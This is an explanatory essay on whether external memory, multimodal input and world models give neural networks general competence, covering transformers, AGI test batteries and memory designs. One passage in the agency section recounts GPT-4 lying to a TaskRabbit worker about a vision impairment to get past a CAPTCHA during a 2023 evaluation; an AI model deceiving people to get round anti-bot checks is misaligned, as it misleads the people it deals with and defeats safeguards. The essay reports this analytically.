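# Whether memory, multimodal input and world models give neural networks human-like general competence, and whether such competence brings agency

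## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. A plain language model takes in only text and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Researchers have tried to extend what it can do by adding parts. An external memory is a store outside the main weights that the model can read, and sometimes write to, while in use. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as images and sound as well as text. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of an environment changes, usually given an action.

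These additions are meant to produce general competence, the ability to perform well across the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including new ones. Many researchers call a machine with that ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is one of several attempts to develop a way to measure it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods will not reach human level without further ingredients. They name near-unlimited context, working memory, learning that continues after training, and training for sound decisions in interactive settings. They also call robust internal world models a key research direction. All fourteen contributors work at Google DeepMind and are reporting opinion in their own field, and opinion about what is missing does not show that adding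 it will be enough.

The first question is whether adding memory, multimodal input and world models to neural networks produces human-like general competence, or whether most of the gain comes from making networks bigger and training them longer. The second is whether a system becomes an agent by becoming generally competent. Agency is the capacity to choose actions in order to bring about outcomes, though accounts differ on what more it requires. If general competence does bring agency, nobody can build a broadly capable tool that doesn't pursue outcomes.

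### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most large language models are transformers, a network design that works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. It must then combine information from different tokens, because the best continuation of "bank" depends on whether "river" came before it.

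Attention does this. From each embedding the network computes three further lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update the token at one position, it multiplies that token's query with the key at every position, which gives a score for each. It converts the scores into fractions that add up to one and averages the values in those proportions. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) writes the step as

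$$\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T})V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions then get a share of zero, so during training the network cannot simply copy the token that it has to predict.

The network adds the result to the token's embedding. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) shows the effect in a network small enough to plot, with digits and a plus sign among its tokens. When the current token is a digit, the addition moves its embedding into a region where any token could come next but the plus sign is the most likely. When the current token is the plus sign at the end of the test sequence, the network correctly predicts 6. Larger models repeat the step in many blocks, with a small ordinary network after each round of attention. GPT-2, an early OpenAI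 model, has 12 blocks, and *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes a version with one block but otherwise the same structure.

At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) sets out how the logits become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software picks either the most likely token or one at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the input and runs the network again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

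Training uses the same calculation on text whose continuation is already known. *Beyond Language* (2024) explains that the network receives a whole sequence at once and predicts the next token at every position in parallel, and that the true sequence is used to adjust the weights. This adjustment normally stops once the model is deployed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and concludes that a model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input.

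A model can take into account only a limited amount of text or other input at one time, called its context window. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists its contents as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), worked examples, and the record of the model's earlier calls to tools. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the window, which researchers call in-context learning. But whatever exceeds the window drops out, and any summary of it loses detail.

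*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The weights correspond to the distant past and the window to the immediate present, and nothing passes from the window into lasting storage. Continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after initial training without losing what came before, would allow that transfer. Some products carry summaries from one session into the next, which *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) dismisses as "a workaround, not learning". That judgment is fair if learning has to change the weights, but whether it has to is part of the dispute about memory.

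### Three kinds of addition

An architectural change alters the network's components and the connections between them. A training change alters the data or feedback used to set the weights and can leave the architecture unchanged. A scaffold, which benchmark reports call a harness, is ordinary software around a model that manages its context, gives it tools and runs it repeatedly. People who disagree about what "the model" can do often switch between these three, and several well-known additions to models involve more than one.

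| Addition | New network parts? | New or changed weights? | Software around the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval into the context window | No | No | Yes |
| Note file | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning training | No | Yes | No |
| Image encoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory bank inside the network | Yes | Yes | No |

In its common form, retrieval means that software searches for passages relevant to the user's request and pastes them into the context window, where the network processes them like any other text. A note file goes further because the system also writes to it. The Memory Company (2026) tested the difference in *Learning on the Job*, using two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. The baseline retrieved from a fixed store. In the other conditions, software distilled each episode into written rules, using either success-and-failure verdicts or corrections, and retrieved the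 rules for similar tasks. All conditions started level, but success rates rose only in the learning conditions, as the store filled. The publisher has an obvious interest in the result, but the design is useful because the weights stayed the same throughout, so the gain cannot have come from a better network.

The word "memory" also refers to a quite different mechanism, a bank of numerical vectors that no text passes through. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) attached such a bank to a frozen model, Flan-T5-XL, and trained small adapter networks to read from it and write to it. Once the adapters are trained, the bank keeps accumulating entries without further training. Jeong tried six designs on a single dataset and presents the work as a pilot, so it shows that the method is possible but gives little evidence of how well it would work in a large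 model.

An image encoder is a second network that turns a picture into vectors of the kind the language model already processes. Engineers have to connect the two and then train the connection, and often the language model as well, on pictures paired with text. Adding an encoder therefore changes both the architecture and the training, so if the combined model does better on some test, the improvement may come from the encoder or from the extra data.

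Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to higher reward, to make a model write out useful intermediate steps before it answers. It does not change the model's architecture. A user can also ask an ordinary model to write out its steps, which changes only the input. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, and even more. They also report that longer reasoning when answering improves performance further.

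Whether a part is a scaffold or an architectural change affects how easily researchers can test it by ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. Ablating a scaffold is easy because researchers can, for example, switch off the note file and run the same network again. For an architectural change, they usually have to train a second network and show that the two had equal data and computing power.

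### Why competence and agency run together

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence already includes an agent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses informal definitions from psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To make this exact they describe an agent π as a policy, a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. An environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward, and the total reward can never exceed 1. The value V is the total that the agent can expect in that environment. Their score adds up these values over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

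$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Simple environments therefore count most, and doing fairly well in many environments counts for more than excelling in one. Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores high in chess and low nearly everywhere else. A crude program that tracks which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, would score higher overall than Deep Blue. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

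Their reason for including a goal is also practical. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no consequence. The environment supplies the goal by issuing the reward. Almost anything qualifies as an agent, even an algorithm that prints the digits of a number. But to score highly, a system must find out what earns reward in a vast range of settings and then do it. Under this definition, a highly intelligent system that pursues nothing is close to a contradiction. This answers the question about agency by definition, and only for a limited kind of agency, because the formula measures success at whatever goal the environment supplies and does not require the system to keep an aim from one environment to the next.

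*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) reviews several other definitions of AGI and finds that generality and agency recur together in them. One of these, by Roli and colleagues (2022), requires a truly general AI to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that outperformed people at all of that work, but only on request and under supervision, would not meet the charter's definition.

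In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate capability and autonomy separately. They rate a system's capability by its performance, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and its generality, either narrow or general. A "Competent AGI" has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval at each step, has six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose the level, and they may decide not to let an AGI run by itself. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the 2007 definition.

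The two scales are linked, though. Morris and colleagues expect the upper levels of autonomy to work well only in systems that can, for instance, recognise when to ask a person for help. This makes competence a condition for useful autonomy, but does not imply that competence produces autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also describes autonomy in the framework as a separate dimension that is not part of the test for AGI.

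*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) further separates autonomy from capability. It describes how a developer could run one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and environment, by changing how much the user takes part. It adds that a weak agent can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they are enough to show that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same. In practice people still confuse the two because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

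### Four cases

Autonomy alone is not enough for agency, as simple machines show. A calculator has neither general competence nor agency. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at the bottom of their scale, as "No AI". It returns 56 for seven times eight, but it doesn't adjust its behaviour to bring about any result beyond the display.

A thermostat-like controller has no general competence either, but it does have a thin sort of agency. It compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off accordingly. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. This is a simple form of goal-directedness, because the controller's tendency to bring about an outcome helps to explain its behaviour. Not everyone would call this agency, though Legg and Hutter's framework would include the thermostat, since they point out that their agent and environment correspond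 to the controller and plant of control theory. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) places the PID controller, a common industrial device for holding a quantity steady, at level 0 on a scale of autonomy, beside a single if-statement and one level below GPT-2. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which seems sensible for such cases until a formal definition of agency requires a yes-or-no answer.

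A strong question-answering model can explain a tax rule, correct a proof and translate a poem, so it has considerable general competence. But its run ends when it has answered a person's question, and nothing checks whether the reply had any effect or tries again if it had none. Such a system is competent but, at least in its outward behaviour, not an agent. Training might still have left tendencies in the network that a single reply does not reveal, and only experiments can settle whether it has.

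The same model behaves differently when it runs in a loop with tools. A scaffold supplies a goal, reads the model's output for commands, carries them out, adds the results to the context window and runs the model again. Calderonio recounts an early example from 2023, in which the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to a cloud server and a browser. When GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, it turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The episode is weaker evidence of agency than it sounds, because the human testers steered GPT-4 with suggestions both when it turned to TaskRabbit and when it answered the worker.

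Calderonio doubts that even an unassisted run would count as agency. He imagines a car factory whose robots find a part missing and improvise a substitute. He argues that a person started the robots and set their purpose, and that the robots only executed a program that already provided for adaptation. This is a serious point about responsibility, but it is less convincing about agency if agency means choosing actions to bring about outcomes, since a person can also act on a goal that someone else assigned.

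The question-answering model and the looped system share every weight. They differ only in the loop, which is software that a competent programmer could write in an afternoon, so at least some agency can come from the loop with no gain in the network's competence. Yet the loop achieves little unless the network produces sensible next steps, and developers increasingly train networks to do that. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far models trained with reinforcement learning already make decisions implicitly, without any explicit planning around them. An answer to the agency question therefore has to specify whether it concerns the network alone or the network with its loop.

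## How human-like general competence is measured

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score, so researchers who want to score real systems have borrowed from the tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies almost every major intelligence test that clinicians give to individuals.

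Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others, but the abilities are distinct enough to change differently with age. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that reasoning about new problems generally peaks and declines earlier in life than acquired knowledge.

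### Ten abilities and their scores

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the theory and assign each one 10 points out of 100. They divide those points among narrower abilities. For example, speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 points for hearing, and rhythm is worth 1. A system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. The battery leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure only the mind.

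| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, reasoning about others' beliefs | 0% | 7% | 3 |
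| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% | 6 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% | 4 |
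| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% | 7 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** | **43** |

Of the 30 points separating the two models, 10 come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, and a new kind of input is a less obvious explanation for that gain. The two models differ in too many ways for the table to show what caused either gain.

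Both models scored zero for storage. To answer the sample questions, a system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before, or repeat a grocery list. A model that keeps nothing between conversations cannot do this.

The battery consists of task descriptions with sample questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders could therefore arrive at different totals.

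These scores date from 2025, and in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a separate index that combines results from many benchmarks. On that index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. Nobody can convert one scale into the other, but 57% is clearly a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

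### What perfect memory, sight and hearing would add

Perfect long-term storage alone would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 67. Perfect vision would add 6 points and perfect hearing 4, bringing the total to 77. The remaining 23 points are in speed (7), working memory (6), retrieval (6), on-the-spot reasoning (3) and general knowledge (1). If the scores are taken literally, storage and the senses account for 20 of the 43 missing points.

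World models contribute little to this total. Hendrycks and colleagues place them under video anomaly detection (judging whether the events in a clip are physically possible), one of five tasks that share the 4 points for visual perception. A good world model should also help with planning, but planning counts for only one point, which GPT-5 already has. A system that could foresee the consequences of its actions weeks ahead might therefore score barely higher on this battery, however useful that ability was.

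The addition is also unreliable because the abilities depend on one another. Some of the storage tests require a system to remember the gist of a film or the layout of a design. GPT-5 could not pass them all with its current visual ability, so a real system could not reach perfect storage while the rest of its profile stayed the same. The addition can also give too low a total. GPT-5 has full marks for working memory in text, and all 6 points it lacks in working memory involve sounds, images or combinations of the two. Several of the speed tests also require fast processing of images or sound. Perfect visual and auditory abilities might therefore raise the total well past 77.

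A high total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They expect a kind of amnesia to limit it severely, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

They are equally wary of "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. Programmers, for instance, load an entire codebase into a long context window, using working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they think it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval similarly reduces the number of invented facts, but it hides the model's unreliable access to what its weights encode and its lack of any lasting record of its experience. They suggest a possible remedy, a module that keeps adjusting the weights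 as the system works.

Whether a workaround should count as the ability itself depends on how reliably it works. A system could answer the question about the grocery list from a good note file, and a user would have little reason to care where the answer came from. Longer tests would reveal more. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes giving a system facts over several days, testing its recall a day and a week later, and plotting how much it forgets. If notes or a long context window are poor substitutes for storage, the curve should show it.

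### The objection to averaging

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average itself, because it lets an exceptional result in one ability make up for total failure in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of means:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s values are a system's scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less.

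A profile of four abilities shows the effect. With scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 280 divided by 4, or 70. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 7,290,000, or about 52. (The harmonic mean is 30.)

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 |
| 100, 90, 90, 10 | 72.5 | 53 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 |
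| 90, 90, 90, 0 | 67.5 | 0 |

Adding ten points to any ability's score raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount. The geometric mean barely changes when those points go to a strong ability, but rises by ten points when they go to the weak one.

Fourati applies the formula to GPT-5's ten scores. The total used is 58, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' current figure, and the geometric mean is 16. Fourati's preferred measure, the average of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

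The case for a stricter formula is that human abilities support each other, so a weak working memory limits reasoning and learning. That is a good reason to distrust the average, but it does not establish how heavily to penalise weak abilities. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because its storage score is zero. Fourati gets 16 by substituting one millionth for each zero, and a floor of one per cent would have given about 39. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within hearing, GPT-5's score drops from 60% to nearly zero, because it earned no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. The same formula would give a profoundly deaf professor a general intelligence score near zero.

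Fourati checks these scores against other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the 24% than to the 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. But benchmark designers choose how difficult to make their tests, so similar percentages are weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing.

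How much better memory raises the overall score depends heavily on the formula used. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Neither figure comes from observing what a system with better memory can do.

Psychology cannot settle such choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but evaluators must choose the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory with different choices. Its measure of generality excludes memory and speed, which are assessed separately, so GPT-5's zero for storage would not lower the model's breadth score.

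### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, criticises earlier batteries, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering only part of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Its own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
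- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these.

The framework treats learning and memory as separate faculties, so a system that recalls old facts but cannot update them fails at learning, and one that acquires a fact and then loses it fails at memory. It does not count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though evaluators should still measure it. The 7 points that GPT-5 lost for slowness would therefore not appear in its profile of faculties.

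Testers first give the system many tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party audits them. Next, a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the testers then calculate what share of those people the system outperforms. The framework does not combine the results into one overall score, which avoids the dispute over averages. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would match or outperform at least half the sample on each one.

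So far the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is mainly a plan. The paper illustrates its profiles with hypothetical systems, and many of the tests it calls for did not yet exist. When Google DeepMind announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. Learning matters most for judging whether added memory works, so the best-designed framework could not yet settle that question in spring 2026.

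The framework recommends testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their products work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the bare model does little to predict how the product will perform. The paper acknowledges an awkward consequence: a model's measured intelligence depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory for history. The paper argues that human participants should at least have the same tools.

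Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval as masking a missing memory ability, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is explicitly neutral about how a system stores information and measures only how much it keeps, for how long and how accurately. A model with an excellent note file could do well by that measure. Testing the whole system is the right way to find out whether a combination of parts is competent, but identifying which part is responsible still takes an ablation.

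### Human-level and human-like

A system is human-level if it matches people's scores, and human-like if it also works the way people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* measures only whether a system is human-level, because it looks at what the system accomplishes and not how. Hendrycks and colleagues aim for something closer to a measure of human-likeness. They ask whether a system has the same narrow abilities as people, and they distrust general tasks that it might solve by compensating for abilities it lacks.

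*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as an open question whether a test item adapted from human tests measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's short-term memory because people can hold only a few items in mind. In a transformer, the digits stay in the context window, where attention can return to any of them. GPT-4's full marks for working memory in text may therefore be weak evidence of anything like human short-term memory.

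Unusual errors are one sign that a model works differently from a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people conversed for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Yet leading models of the period often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", a mistake few people would make, probably because language models receive tokens rather than letters. GPT-5 also reads tokens but earned the point for letters in Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, so correcting an error does not make the underlying process more human.

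People and language models also differ in how much experience they need, which a final score does not measure. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the models are strongest in knowledge, language and mathematics, where they can draw on all that data. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, where the test-taker must discover an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback. People can do a good deal with little preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 is solvable by humans with no prior training.

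Human-level performance is enough for someone who only wants a particular job done. Whether the competence is also human-like matters when a test score has to predict performance on something else. An examiner can assume that a candidate who passes a calculus exam can also count the letters in a word, because experience with people supports the inference. If a machine reached the same score in a different way, each such inference needs its own evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

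### Whether the tests look for goals

Neither framework tests whether a system has goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, but the examiner supplies the goal. In their sample problem, the system must plan a 14-day trip through three cities that fits a set of flights and an appointment with a friend. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" separately from AGI, as AI that could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and say that this and other strategically important types of AI could arrive before or after AGI. Their definitions therefore separate competence from agency, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition combines them.

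*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* comes closer, because its executive functions include the ability to set and maintain goals, but it leaves a full account of propensities (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) to other work. Some older uses of the term "AGI" were broader. The paper notes that a 2007 book on AGI included "autonomous self-control" in its description of such systems. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* explicitly divides the work, using CHC tests for what a system can think and a separate scale for what it can reliably do when deployed. Even ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like tests, measures success at games that its designers chose, although ARC Prize (2026) says it rewards agents for setting their own goals when the objective is unclear. A system that could set goals but did so only when asked would score the same on either framework as one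 that set them unprompted.

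## External memory and learning after training

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information because it saves nothing from a conversation to a lasting store. Engineers have four main ways to add one, which differ in what the system writes, when it writes, how it reads the result back and how it fails. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the size of a store does not determine how long its contents stay useful. A store that keeps an exact copy of every recent token fills up quickly, while a small one that compresses heavily can hold a rough summary of a very long text.

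### Reading from a memory matrix

The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2014, joined a neural network to a table of numbers. Each row of this memory matrix holds one vector. To read, the network produces a key k, compares it with every row m and converts the similarities s into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, s(k, m_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, s(k, m_j))}, \qquad r = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

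The result r is a weighted average of the rows, and β controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. Suppose three rows begin with the numbers 10, 20 and 30 and have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the key. When β is 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result begins with about 14.2. When β is 10, nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and the result begins with 10.07.

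The network also writes at every step, partly erasing rows and adding new content to them, again in proportion to a set of weights. Because every row contributes a little to a read, a small change in the key makes a small change in the result. Ordinary training uses this to calculate how to adjust the key, which it could not do if a lookup returned exactly one row. But when several rows resemble the key, the read returns a mixture that matches none of them. The network must also compare the key with every row each time, so a larger memory is slower to read.

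Attention in a transformer uses the same formula, with the keys and values of earlier tokens in place of the matrix. It differs in how it stores information, because a transformer adds a key and a value for each new token and never revises the old ones. This record is precise but keeps growing. Chen (2026) notes in *Mela* that the computation in standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation.

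### Retrieving stored text

In retrieval, software compares embeddings to choose which passages to paste into the context window. It splits documents or past conversations into passages and stores each with its embedding, usually in advance. When a question arrives, the software embeds it and selects the few passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

The ranking is the weak point, because a passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. If a user asks where to book dinner for her sister's birthday, the closest match may be an old chat about birthday dinners, while the passage that matters is a brief mention of a shellfish allergy. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElasticMem* that a pasted passage also takes up space according to its length, not its usefulness, so a long irrelevant passage can crowd out a short decisive one.

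Feng and colleagues' system, ElasticMem, searches its memory store using the language model's internal state after the model has read the question. A small second network then decides how much of each retrieved passage to pass on, which may be nothing. The passages enter the model as vectors rather than text. Reinforcement learning trains the system based on whether the final answer or action was right. Feng and colleagues tested it on two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (weights). On four sets of questions about long conversations and user histories, average accuracy was 26.2% and 24.6% higher, respectively, than that of the best competing method. These are relative gains, so they would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 50%. Training also adjusts the language model while the store stays frozen, so the gains come from the trained system as a whole rather than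 from a better store.

Feng and colleagues build the store in advance, which leaves open how a system should maintain one during use. For example, when a user moves house, the store holds both the old and new addresses until something removes one.

### Notes and compaction

A scaffold can save memories during a task. In one arrangement, the model chooses notes to keep, and the scaffold puts them back into the context window at each later step. In another, called compaction, the scaffold replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary when the window fills up. In both cases, the model reads the stored text in its context window through ordinary attention.

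Both methods require a decision about what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. A programmer's agent may summarise forty failed attempts as "fixed the login bug" and lose the one error message that would have explained the next failure. Zhoubian and colleagues leave scaffolds out of their survey, but they list irreversible loss and bias in later retrieval as dangers for networks that discard or condense their own stored entries, and both dangers apply here. A false note can do more damage than a missing one, because the model will read it as fact at every step. Notes can also carry an unfinished goal into a later session, which bears on where goal-directed behaviour comes from.

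### Weights that change during use

The remaining approach stores information by training a network while it is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni proposed the best-known version, Titans, in 2024. The memory is a small neural network M, separate from the main model. For each new piece of text the system computes a key and a value, and it adjusts M so that the key will produce the value. The error to reduce is

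$$\ell(M) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

and the update has two parts:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. Titans treats the gradient as a measure of surprise because it is zero when M already outputs the correct value and large when M's output is far from that value. The step size θ sets how strongly a surprise changes the memory. The momentum term, η times the previous change, keeps a surprise influencing the memory for several steps. The share of the old memory that each update erases is α. (Chen uses the same letter for the share that survives.) Training sets how θ, η and α behave, so they need not be constant.

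A one-number memory, M, illustrates the rule. M starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size is 0.25, with no momentum or forgetting. M times the key is 0, so the squared error is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4. The update adds 0.25 × 4, so M becomes 1. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2, and M becomes 1.5. Each repetition halves the difference between M and 2.

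With a momentum of 0.5, the second update also adds half of the first one, which takes M to 2. Half of that second change then carries over into the third update and takes M to 2.5, so momentum speeds up learning but risks overshooting. With a forgetting share of 0.1 and no momentum, the second update takes M to 1.4 instead of 1.5. After many repetitions, M settles at about 1.67 and never reaches 2, because every update erases a little of what earlier updates stored.

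To read from memory, the system passes a query through M and takes the output, leaving M unchanged. M stays the same size however long the text is, but its output is only an approximation. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) explain why a low error does not guarantee a useful memory. Later queries may not match any stored key, and true attention can combine values from several places at once, whereas the update rule trains M only on single key-value pairs. Zhoubian and colleagues also list drift and instability among the risks of writing memories this way.

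### Two tests of updated weights

Pan and Behrouz added memories of this type to an already trained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They restricted attention in its first four layers to segments of 512 tokens, which cut off those layers' access to earlier text, and added small memory networks to each of them to compensate. They kept the original weights frozen. The additions contain 17 million trainable parameters, a little over 1% of the model.

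| Test (accuracy, %) | Original model | Restricted, no memory | Restricted, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions on long stories and articles) | 43.3 | 23.9 | 40.5 |
| LongHealth (questions on patient records) | 54.3 | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| Finding one hidden item in 32,000 tokens | 99.3 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| Answering several queries about 32,000 tokens | 83.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |

The gains over the middle column are large partly because the researchers had deliberately damaged the model it describes. That model's 23.9% on QuALITY is about what guessing would give, since each question has four possible answers. The memory restores about 85% of the lost performance on QuALITY and about two-thirds on LongHealth. Some of the recovery on QuALITY may come from the last stage of training, which used that benchmark's practice questions.

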